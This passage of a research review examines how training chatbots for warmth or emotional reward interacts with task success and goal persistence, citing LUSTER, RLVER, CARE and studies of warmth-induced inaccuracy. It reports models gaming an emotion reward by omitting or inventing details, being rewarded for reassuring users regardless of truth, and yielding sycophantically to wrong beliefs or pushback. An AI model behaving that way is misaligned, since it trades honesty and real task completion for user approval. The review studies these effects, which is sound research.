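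The emotion reward covers a single turn. LUSTER samples six alternative replies to the same message, and the simulated user reacts to each. A positive reaction counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as -1. The reward for a reply is

$$r_t = \frac{m - \bar{m}}{s}$$

where $m$ is the reaction to that reply, and $\bar{m}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all six reactions. Suppose two reactions are positive, three neutral and one negative. The rewards are then about 1.2, -0.2 and -1.7. A customer who has just learned that a hotel is full may be unhappy whatever the assistant replies, so comparing replies to the same message credits each one only for the difference it made.

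The success reward covers the whole conversation. Each turn costs 1 point, and the conversation ends with 80 points for success or -40 for failure. One network predicts the remaining total given the action LUSTER has just chosen, and a second predicts it without knowing the action. The difference between the predictions, $A_t$, estimates how much the action helped. The two rewards then form a weighted sum:

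$$R_t = r_t + 0.1\,A_t$$

The weight of 0.1 has a larger effect than it appears to, because success and failure are 120 points apart. An action that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points has an $A_t$ of about 12, which adds about 1.2 to the reward, as much as a positive reaction does in the example.

The two rewards also depend on different parts of a turn. The first network evaluates an action from its type alone, without the wording of the reply, while the simulated user reacts to the wording. LUSTER can therefore improve its choice of actions partly independently of its phrasing. A counselling model has less room for this because most of what a counsellor does is in the wording.

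### What each reward achieved

Feng and colleagues tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations, using three measures:

- **Success** is the share of conversations in which the user gets the requested information, an option that meets their conditions, and any booking they need.
- **Sentiment** is the user's average emotion over the conversation, from -1 to 1.
- **Concept error** is how often a reply omits details that LUSTER had planned to give or adds details that it had not.

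Success and sentiment correspond only roughly to persistence and responsiveness. An assistant can persist at a task and still fail, and a user may be pleased simply because the assistant found a hotel.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. Feng and colleagues repeated them with Phi-3.5-mini, which had performed worst after imitation training among the models they tried. Each row after the first shows the first row's model with reinforcement learning added.

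| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Llama: concept error | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment | Phi: concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

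Rewarding Llama for emotion alone improved sentiment but cut success by almost six points, more than chance differences between conversations would explain. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user can react well to a reply even when details are missing or invented, which is consistent with the rise in concept error. Training on one quality also weakened the other in the counselling experiments.

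Rewarding both aims raised both measures above their starting points, as the third view predicts. However, joint training raised sentiment by only 0.010, about a sixth of the 0.062 gain from the emotion reward alone.

The emotion reward also contributed little to the improvement in success. The success reward alone raised Llama's success rate to 56.9%, close enough to the 58.0% reached with both rewards that chance could explain the gap, and left user sentiment almost unchanged. Rewarding emotion alone, however, lowered Llama's success rate considerably.

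The results for Phi fit the third view less well. Rewarding emotion alone did not visibly harm success, which rose from 47.5% to 49.8%. Joint training raised success to 51.2%, but the difference between the two methods could be chance, and sentiment was clearly lower than with the emotion reward. A developer using Phi could reasonably choose the version trained on emotion alone.

Feng and colleagues suspect that training on emotion alone is unstable and that different models exploit the reward in different ways. Phi's lower starting point may also matter, because a model that fails more often has more chances to please users by fixing its failures. A reward for emotion may therefore lead it to complete more tasks. The study doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

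### What a weighted sum can guarantee

The theory behind weighted rewards gives the third view some support. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states the standard result that if every aim has a positive weight, the model with the highest weighted sum can't improve on one aim without losing on another. If an aim has a weight of zero, this is no longer guaranteed, and the best-scoring model may be able to improve on that aim without losing on the others. A developer who rewards only responsiveness may therefore end up with a model that could have been more persistent without being less responsive.

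The result doesn't guarantee that both scores will rise during training. Suppose a model scores 70 for persistence and 60 for responsiveness, weighted equally. Training would favour a version that scores 65 and 75 because its average is higher, even though its persistence is lower. A developer who wants neither score to fall has to add that as a separate condition or adjust the weights until neither does.

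*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes that weighted sums can also miss a good compromise. For example, three models might score 90 and 40, 40 and 90, and 60 and 60 on the two aims. None beats another on both aims, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. Yet the balanced model never has the highest weighted sum. With equal weights it scores 60 and the others score 65, and any other weighting raises the score of one of the extremes. A developer might still want the balanced model for counselling.

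Feng and colleagues report only one weighting of LUSTER's rewards. Training with several smaller weights on success would show how much more of the sentiment gain LUSTER could keep before success fell below its starting point.

### LUSTER with real users

Feng and colleagues also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to complete enquiries and bookings using LUSTER, LUSTER-base (a version with no emotion labels or reinforcement learning), and EmoLoop (an earlier emotion-aware system). The participants reported whether the system had provided everything they needed and rated their own sentiment afterwards from 1 to 5.

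| System | Valid ratings | Reported success | Sentiment, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 86 | 82.6% | 3.86 |
| LUSTER-base | 98 | 87.8% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER | 99 | 90.9% | 4.22 |

LUSTER came first on both measures, but only its lead over EmoLoop was statistically significant. EmoLoop has a different architecture, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. LUSTER-base is a closer comparison, but with about 100 ratings per system, LUSTER's three-point lead over it in success could easily be chance. No participants used the versions trained on a single reward, so the trial can't show whether the drop in success under the emotion reward would occur with real people.

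The differences are clearer in the conversation logs. LUSTER asked for clarification in 72.7% of conversations, compared with 53.1% for LUSTER-base, and closed warmly in 22.2%, compared with 10.2%. Signs of user satisfaction were also more common with LUSTER, at 69.7% compared with 54.1%. Asking for a missing detail responds to what the user has said and moves the booking forward, so it is a plausible way for the two aims to improve together.

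LUSTER was sometimes too persistent. When one user who already had the information they wanted wrote "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER asked for a travel day, departure point and destination, so in this case more persistence made it less responsive.

### Rewarding emotion in supportive conversations

Emotional support is a test of the third view in conversations closer to counselling, where the user often wants comfort first and may later want help with the problem. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for these conversations with simulated users, each given a personality, a background story and a hidden wish. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The only reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100.

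The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average final emotion score from 13.3 to 79.2 in its best version, which writes out its reasoning before each reply. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

Wang, Ma and colleagues had a judge model rate the trained models on five abilities. One of them, dialogue guidance, is the ability to lead a user from expressing feelings toward working on the problem, at a pace that suits the user. This rating was not part of the reward, but every trained version in the main experiment scored higher than the base model on all five abilities.

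The hidden wishes may explain how a reward for emotion improved guidance. In 250 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants advice, analysis or help with self-reflection, and a model that only sympathised would leave them dissatisfied. In the rest, the user wants to be heard, praised, shown deep empathy or told that they are not at fault. The model therefore earns reward for giving direction when the user wants it, but also for telling a user that they did nothing wrong, whether or not that is true.

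RLVER's style nevertheless shifted sharply from solving problems to showing empathy. On a scale from -5 (focused on solutions) to 5 (focused on empathy), the model began at -4.5 and ended above 4. Advice remained rare throughout training, but in the best version it went from making the user feel worse to making them feel better. The model may have become better at choosing when to advise, even though most of its replies still focused on empathy.

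Training with a more reserved simulated user exposed a weakness in the single reward. This user hid their wish more carefully and responded well only to replies that addressed it. The model still became more empathetic and insightful, but it improved little at guidance and became worse at proposing solutions. Wang, Ma and colleagues think most of these conversations never reached the point where advice was appropriate. If so, the model had little chance to learn that advice could be rewarded.

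### Changing what the reward favours from turn to turn

Later methods reward practical help explicitly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, track three unmet needs of a simulated user: to be understood, to be comforted and to be able to move forward. They treat the needs as coordinates and reward each reply for reducing the distance to zero:

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t, \qquad d_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

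Suppose the needs for understanding, comfort and moving forward are 2, 6 and 3, so the distance is 7. A reply that reduces the need for comfort by 2 earns about 1.6, while one that reduces the need to move forward by 2 earns about 0.6. The formula gives the most credit for meeting the largest unmet need, so the priority shifts as the conversation progresses. MICA also credits each reply for progress in later turns, since a comforting remark may make a later suggestion acceptable.

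*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, which sets the priorities explicitly, much as SocialRL does with its changing weights. Before each reply, a separate model reads the conversation and writes a scoring guide with criteria and weights for the same three needs. It gave comfort a weight of 0.45 when a parent blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, and gave practical help the same weight when a user was frustrated by a leaking pipe and an unresponsive brother.

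The model that writes the guides learned from examples and from people's choices between replies. On average, it gave comfort the most weight early in a conversation and understanding the most from about the eighth turn. It gave practical help little weight overall, so CARE did not learn to move simply from comfort to action.

Adapting the guide made a large difference. CARE scored 91.4 on a benchmark that measures the simulated user's final emotion. It scored 64.2 when the three needs had equal weights, and only 41.6 when the weights were adaptive but the criteria were fixed. Adapting the criteria to each reply apparently mattered even more than adapting the weights.

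The final emotion score combines warmth and direction, but Huang and colleagues also report separate scores from a test of emotional intelligence. The table shows the warmth and practical support scores for Qwen2.5-7B before and after each kind of training. The version of CARE shown is RLVER with its reward replaced.

| Judge model | Before training | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.41 / 8.85 | 10.50 / 9.23 | 11.18 / 9.88 | 9.96 / 10.60 |
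| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.05 / 7.49 | 7.42 / 7.19 | 9.27 / 8.67 | 7.22 / 10.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.65 / 5.67 | 10.19 / 5.56 | 10.56 / 5.33 | 7.78 / 6.49 |

RLVER made the model somewhat warmer but did not consistently change its practical support. CARE raised practical support scores with all three judges, while warmth scores barely changed with two judges and fell clearly with GPT-5.5. MICA came closest to the result that the third view predicts, with higher scores on both measures from two of the three judges.

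CARE's loss of warmth is surprising because comfort was one of the three things it rewarded. This may be because its definition of comfort discourages exaggerated or formulaic empathy, some of which a judge might count as warmth. The starting model matters too. When Huang and colleagues applied CARE to the newer 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, warmth and practical support both rose. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only judge of those models, and a smaller model from the same family had scored replies during training.

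Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also compared replies from CARE, MICA and RLVER without knowing which was which. They chose CARE's in 51.5% of the cases where they had a preference. They were asked for the best reply overall, so their votes don't show how they weighed warmth against direction.

### Combining two aims in preference training

All of these systems learned by talking to simulated users. A developer who has only pairs of replies, as in the counselling study, can use multi-objective DPO instead. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train on pairs that reflect one aim and adjust each pair according to a reward for the other. For counselling, the pairs could reflect attunement and the reward could measure persistence. The loss would be

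$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_a}\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)] - w_p\,[r_p(y_w) - r_p(y_l)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

As in ordinary DPO, $\rho(y)$ is the probability of a reply under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. The weights on attunement and persistence, $w_a$ and $w_p$, add up to 1, and $r_p$ is the persistence reward. If $w_p$ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO.

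The last term changes how far training separates the two replies. In the table, the weights are equal, $\beta = 0.5$, and training continues on one pair until the value inside $\sigma$ corresponds to a two-thirds chance of preferring $y_w$. The table shows the resulting change in the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

| Preferred reply's persistence reward, compared with the rejected reply's | Change in relative probability |
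|---|---|
| 1 point higher | × 5.4 |
| The same | × 2 |
| 1 point lower | × 0.74 |

Training makes a gentle reply much more likely if the reply also keeps pursuing the goal. A gentle reply that scores one point lower on persistence than a lecture becomes slightly less likely relative to the lecture, because its higher attunement score doesn't make up the difference. The method can therefore penalize lost persistence, but it still needs examples of replies that do well on both aims.

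Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the method on balancing helpfulness with harmlessness and on writing long answers to questions. The method matched or outperformed the alternatives and used about a third of the computation of the equivalent reinforcement learning. Each choice of weights requires its own training run, although a developer can also train a single model that takes the weights as an input, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* explains.

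Weight interpolation is simpler. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), the developer trains one copy of a model for each reward and then averages the copies' parameters. A developer who trained one copy for attunement and another for persistence could produce any mixture of the two without further training, then test the mixtures to choose one.

Chen and colleagues tested neither method, though they call multi-objective optimisers a natural next step. Their mixed preference set, which lowered persistence, varied only which failures the training penalised. Interpolating between their existing models would probably achieve little, because the version of Qwen3-8B trained against capitulation hardly differed from its base. Averaging it with the version trained against confrontation would mostly weaken the effect of the latter's training.

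Multi-objective DPO would better test whether both aims improve when both are rewarded. The existing 0 to 3 scores for goal persistence could supply the second reward, but a reward model trained on direct comparisons of persistence could detect differences that this coarse scale misses.

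## Whether responsiveness or fine-tuning itself causes the loss

A model may yield more to the user after training because the training taught it to be responsive, or because any narrow further training disrupts habits it learned in earlier, broader training. The counselling experiments don't show which explanation is right. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate good replies, it became less persistent without becoming more attuned, whereas an instruction alone made it much more attuned, with a smaller and uncertain loss of persistence. There are better controls in the dispute over warmth, where two research groups trained models on conversations from the same collection and drew opposite conclusions.

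Both groups measured how often models answer questions correctly and how often they show sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Neither measured persistence toward a conversational goal. Sycophancy resembles capitulation because in both cases the user's stated view makes the model's reply worse. A wrong answer to a plain trivia question doesn't resemble capitulation, since the user has stated no view. Even the resemblance between sycophancy and capitulation is partial, because correcting a false belief requires contradicting it, while a counsellor can keep the subject of drinking open without contradicting the client. The warmth studies can therefore suggest whether responsive training makes models give way, but not how much persistence a counselling model would lose.

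### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started from 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content, then trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B up to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. To some questions they added a remark about the user's mood or attitude to the model, a wrong belief such as "I think the answer is London", or both.

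| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 points. That range seems to describe the worst-affected models and conditions, because the average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points and the largest average in the table is about 12.

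When the user stated a wrong belief, warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the original models. Their error rate was already about seven points higher when the user stated no belief, so only about four of the 11 points reflect extra yielding to the user. Those four points are the part of the study most relevant to persistence.

To test whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original models' to 3 points above. They were lower than the warm models' rates in every condition, significantly so in 79%. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except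 that Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the five, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

### The same conversations without a change of tone

In an October reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) attribute the declines to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tasks used to test the model. The shared ChatGPT conversations used for training run over several turns and cover many kinds of requests, while most of the tests ask a single question with a right answer. A model that learns to write like the conversations may get worse at the tests, whatever its tone.

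They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each of three versions of it. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original replies. The warm version used the style of Ibrahim and colleagues throughout. The adaptive version varied the tone by subject: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting a user, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for personal troubles. Each cell gives the change from the untrained model in points out of 100, in the order no-tone, warm, adaptive.

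| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | -14 / +2 / -9 | +1 / -3 / +8 | -27 / -23 / -17 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | -9 / -9 / -6 | -9 / -6 / -7 | -3 / -2 / -2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | -2 / -6 / -7 | -5 / -9 / -5 | -14 / -5 / -12 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | -2 / -3 / +2 | -3 / -4 / -5 | -10 / -9 / -10 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | -16 / -8 / +20 | +32 / +34 / +37 | -26 / -11 / +4 |

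In ten of the fifteen comparisons, the no-tone model did no better than the warm one. In the other five, the warm model did worse by one to four points. If Ibrahim and colleagues had used this control, they would have had to attribute much of the loss in small models to fine-tuning itself.

Some of these losses may not be losses of ability. Before training, a prompt asking for warmth raised Llama's mathematics score from only 39 to 65. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the long prompt helping the model organise its reasoning. Since the score depends so much on the prompt, its 14-point drop after training could reflect a change in how the model sets out its answers.

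The reply provides much less evidence about yielding. In its sycophancy test, users give their views on politics, philosophy and language research before the model is asked for its own. All three models already chose the answer matching the user's view at least 93% of the time before any training, and training on the shared conversations never changed that rate by more than 2.3 points. Agreement had so little room to rise that the test could hardly have detected an effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues therefore leave largely unanswered the finding about false beliefs, which matters most for persistence.

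### Matching the data to the task

If mismatched data causes the damage, better-matched data should prevent it. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples, many of them from the training portions of the same tests, and made a warm version and an adaptive version. Training on these examples did less damage. DeepSeek's mathematics score, which had fallen by 27 points after no-tone training, did not change with either version. Llama's score on the common-misconceptions test held steady with the warm version and fell by 3 points with the adaptive one.

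This result is weaker support for distribution shift than it looks. Both versions of the matched data gave the models practice on material resembling the tests. One pass through this smaller set in batches of 32 also takes only about 150 updates, compared with about 500 for the shared conversations. Fewer updates should do less harm, although Shi and colleagues present the smaller set as making the result more impressive. The experiment also had no neutral version of the matched data, so it can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the examples.

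The matched data use the same prompts with two tones, uniformly warm and adaptive. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere. Warm training on these data lowered honesty by 23 points on Llama, 9 on Qwen3 and 13 on DeepSeek. Adaptive training lowered it by 8 points on Llama and 6 on DeepSeek but raised it by 20 on Qwen3. On Llama, adaptive training also raised the share of answers that differed from the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, while warm training left it unchanged. However, the warm models matched or beat the adaptive ones on common misconceptions and medical exams in all three families.

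The model also learned more than tone from the adaptive data. The firm examples involved users who were wrong or wanted agreement, so firm replies probably disagreed more plainly than warm ones. A developer may welcome that, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate warmth.

A small reinforcement-learning test by Shi and colleagues did not use the shared conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward based mainly on a judge model's ratings of empathy. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its scores on mathematics and common misconceptions did not change, but those on general knowledge and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The honesty result is based on 125 items, and the drop could easily be due to chance. The test covered one model and one run, without a comparison run using a reward unrelated to empathy, so it is only weak evidence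 that rewarding empathy itself lowers other scores. Similarly, the booking assistant LUSTER completed fewer tasks when its reward covered only emotion.

### Weighing the two controls

Cold training and no-tone training test different things. The cold control uses the same conversations and the same rewriter, GPT-4o, but a different style, so it shows that a warm style does more harm than a cold one. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is harmless. Suppose training on these conversations lowers a model's accuracy by five points, and learning to be concise and direct raises it by five. The cold model would then score the same as the original, and the damage wouldn't show in its score. Llama-70b improved after cold training, so directness may well have helped.

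The no-tone control estimates the damage from training more directly, but its training replies differ from the warm ones in more than tone. The no-tone models learned from an older ChatGPT's unedited replies, while the warm models learned from a later rewrite. If the rewriting also improved the answers, it would make warmth look less harmful than it is. Shi and colleagues also don't report how much their results vary between training runs, and with 500 trivia questions, a four-point gap between two models could be chance.

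The two groups also ran their controls on different models. The cold control covered Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, while the no-tone control covered only 8-billion-parameter models. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that both groups made warm, was also the only one that lost general knowledge in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, possibly because small models are easier to disrupt.

The studies also differed in how much they trained their models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the open models for about 200 updates before testing, while Shi and colleagues used about 500, at twice the learning rate. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. Heavier training on smaller models should cause more of the general damage that Shi and colleagues found, so the effect of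 style should be easier to see with lighter training on larger models. The cold version of GPT-4o is weaker evidence for the same reason, because Ibrahim and colleagues had to train it at less than half the learning rate of the warm version.

Prompting can change a model's tone without changing its weights, so fine-tuning can't be responsible for any accuracy lost this way. When Ibrahim and colleagues told the original models to be warm, accuracy often fell, though by less, and less consistently, than after training. The drop reached 14 points on Qwen-32b and 12 on Llama-70b when the question contained wrong beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that the effect varied by model and task. A similar prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73 to 62 and halved Llama's medical-reasoning score, but left Llama's general-knowledge score intact.

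Current models show the same effect on a smaller scale. *FIGS* (2026) compares prompts on a test of sycophancy over several turns. Two of the prompts share rules for holding a position under pressure, but one specifies a neutral tone and the other specifies proportionate warmth and attention to what the user discloses. The warmer prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 24.9%, with almost no failures to acknowledge the user's feelings. The neutral prompt cut sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points across the four models, but responses failed to acknowledge feelings in 8% to 42% of samples. Telling a model to hold its position evidently reduces sycophancy more than telling it to be cold does, although the warmer prompt still leaves models more sycophantic than the neutral one.

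Both causes are probably real. Training on mismatched conversations accounts for much of the accuracy loss in small models, but not for the extra agreement with false beliefs in larger ones. In the larger models, the cold control and the prompts both suggest that warmth is the cause.

### Yielding without warmth training

Models also learn to abandon correct answers when users object from training unrelated to warmth. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested models at successive stages, from pretraining on raw text to release. After a model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every model with assistant training abandoned its answer more often than the pretrained model it was built from, even on the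 20% of questions where it had been most certain. In the Tülu-3 family, the tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it.

This exchange resembles a client's objection more than a trivia question does, because the model has taken a position and the user pushes back without giving a reason. The result shows that fine-tuning can make a model yield when it barely did before. Responsiveness could still be the cause, however, because ordinary assistant training includes many polite and accommodating replies.

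Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced the loss to a difference between the models that wrote the training replies, rather than to warmth or general disturbance. They studied OLMo-3-7B, whose training data is public. Its rate of dropping correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although hardly any of the training pairs showed a user disputing a fact. In about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to pushback more than twenty times as often as the smaller one, and DPO passed this tendency on to OLMo-3-7B through replies about other things.

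The researchers confirmed this by reversing the labels. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the smaller model's replies preferred gave 0.6%. A general disturbance from fine-tuning should have moved both rates in the same direction. Training the model to imitate only the preferred replies produced less than half the rise seen with DPO. In the counselling study, the preferred and rejected replies also often came from different writers, so some of the lost persistence could reflect differences between those writers unrelated to gentleness.

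Whether fine-tuning weakens refusals of harmful requests also depends on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary instruction-style fine-tuning often weakened refusals, while task-style data mostly did not. They also report that the models' internal representations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

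### A model trained to persuade

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing persistence, because it gives a model a goal to defend. The model holds $100, which it may donate or invest, but it is instructed to keep as much as possible. Another model asks it for money over up to ten turns. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues and entered it in a tournament alongside the version without this training, with the same instructions and opponents.

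| Qwen3-8B when holding the money | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount given on the first turn | $4.71 | $29.78 |
| Games with a concession on the first turn | 14% | 71% |
| Share of the $100 given away by the end | 12.4% | 83.5% |

Training on persuasion made the model less stubborn, contrary to what one might expect. Sadab and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the data. The assistant is the persuader in every dialogue, so it almost never has to decline a request. The model learned to keep asking but saw hardly any examples of how to say no.

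A second experiment supports the idea that the examples matter. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 replies from games in which two very firm models had given nothing away. The share that Qwen3-4B gave away fell from 94.8% to 1.0%. This training was also narrow, so narrow training can strengthen a model's persistence toward its goal when the examples show persistence.

The persuasion result still doesn't separate the effect of responsiveness from the effect of training without refusals. Sadab and colleagues added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's turns in the training dialogues, so the model practised responding to feelings while seeing no examples of declining. Some of the dialogues were also about charity, and a model that has rehearsed arguments for donating may donate more readily. The researchers did not train a comparison model on dialogues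 that include refusals. They also ran the original model through an online service and the trained one as a compressed local copy, though this difference seems unlikely to explain so large a change.

### Controls for a study of persistence

A study of persistence could separate these causes by varying tone and goal-keeping independently. One writer, human or model, would answer the same client messages in four ways, one for each combination of tone and goal-keeping, and the researchers would train a copy of the model on each set of answers. The table shows how each cause would affect persistence if it acted alone.

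| Replies used for training | Fine-tuning itself | Responsiveness | Missing examples of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, keep the goal | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Responsive, keep the goal | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Neutral, leave the goal aside | Falls | Holds | Falls |
| Responsive, leave the goal aside | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Several things may cause the loss, and the differences between rows would show how much each contributes. The neutral replies should be edited, but not to sound cold. If the same writer produces all four sets at similar lengths, the comparison avoids the main weakness of both warmth controls.

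Chen and colleagues' imitation run belongs in the second row because its examples were gentle and kept the goal. Persistence still fell, which is evidence that a lack of examples that keep the goal is not the only cause, although many of the examples may have been less persistent than the model already was. The drop is consistent with both other explanations, responsiveness and fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on neutral replies that keep the goal would help to decide between them.

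Several further controls would deal with problems that the table leaves out:

- Researchers should compare the models after they have moved a similar distance from the base model, because a more heavily trained model may lose persistence for that reason alone.
- For preference training, they should also reverse the labels. If preferring gentle replies lowers persistence and preferring pushy ones raises it, general disturbance can't be the whole explanation.
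- Prompts should ask the untrained model for responsiveness with and without a reminder of the goal, to show what responsiveness costs when no weights change.
- Every version needs several training runs and the same test of persistence, preferably with a warning to the judge not to reward pushiness.

At the scale of the counselling study, three runs of each of the four versions would take about half a day on one GPU.

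## Whether a softer reply changes the outcome of a whole conversation

Those controls would show whether training makes a model's replies less persistent, but a developer also needs to know whether less persistent replies lead to worse results. A translation request can be completed in one reply, so scoring that reply is enough. In counselling, health coaching, tutoring and task assistance, success becomes visible only after many turns, when the client drinks less, the student solves the next problem alone or the customer has a ticket. A small loss of direction in each reply could add up to a failed conversation, but softer replies could also keep someone talking who would otherwise have left.

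Scores for single replies can't show whether a softer reply changes the outcome of a whole conversation. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) reports research suggesting that language models write better isolated empathetic replies than human counsellors do, but says few researchers had studied how the models behave over a session.

### How one concession can end or extend a conversation

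Suppose a client has asked a health-coaching assistant to help them walk every evening. On the third day the client writes, "I'm exhausted. I'm not going out tonight." The assistant replies, "That sounds like a long day. Give yourself the night off." Chen and colleagues would score this reply as a capitulation, with high attunement and low goal persistence.

The same reply, with the same scores, can lead to different outcomes. In one continuation, the client says thanks and closes the app. The next evening they skip the walk again because a night off was fine the day before, and within a week they have stopped opening the app. In another continuation, the client is relieved not to get a lecture and adds that evenings have been bad since they changed jobs. The assistant asks when they have the most energy, and they settle on a walk at lunchtime. The concession ended the effort in the first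 case, but in the second it brought out a problem with the plan that a push to go out that evening might never have uncovered.

The result depends on how many people stay and on how many of those who stay reach the goal. If $q$ is the chance that a person continues after each turn, $n$ is the number of turns and $s$ is the success rate among those who stay to the end, then

$$P(\text{success}) = q^{\,n}\, s$$

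Suppose a firm assistant loses 5% of its remaining users at every turn and a gentler one loses 2%. After 15 turns, 46% of users are still talking to the firm assistant and 74% to the gentler one. If half of the firm assistant's remaining users reach the goal, its overall success rate is 23%. The gentler assistant matches that rate if 31% of its remaining users reach the goal. If its concessions push that share below 31%, it does worse overall, even though its users stay longer.

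A responsiveness score may give some information about $q$, and a persistence score about $s$, but only whole conversations can show the size of the effect.

### Two routes to change in human counselling

Most of the evidence on real outcomes comes from counselling between people. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of them drinkers or drug users. They tested two explanations of how motivational interviewing (MI) works. In the technical explanation, the counsellor's skills change what clients say about changing, which predicts what they later do. In the relational explanation, clients change because the counsellor is empathetic and shows "MI spirit", which raters score from their overall impression of how collaborative the counsellor is and how well they respect the client's autonomy.

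The table shows the pooled correlations. Behaviour consistent with MI includes open questions, reflections and affirmations, while inconsistent behaviour includes confrontation, warnings and unrequested advice. The outcome is a risk behaviour such as drinking, so a negative correlation is good.

| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MI-consistent behaviour and change talk | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent behaviour and sustain talk | 0.40 |
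| MI-inconsistent behaviour and sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Share of behaviour consistent with MI, and change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.11 |
| That share of change talk and later risk behaviour | -0.16 |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risk behaviour | 0.19 |
| Amount of change talk and later risk behaviour | -0.01 (p = 0.98) |
| Counsellor's empathy and later risk behaviour | -0.04 (p = 0.20) |
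| MI spirit and later risk behaviour | -0.04 (p = 0.18) |

The first two correlations are large partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. The shares avoid this problem but support the technical route only weakly. If the whole effect occurred through that route, a counsellor one standard deviation above average in MI consistency would have clients whose later risk behaviour was about 0.02 standard deviations lower (0.11 × 0.16). That difference would be too small to notice in any single conversation.

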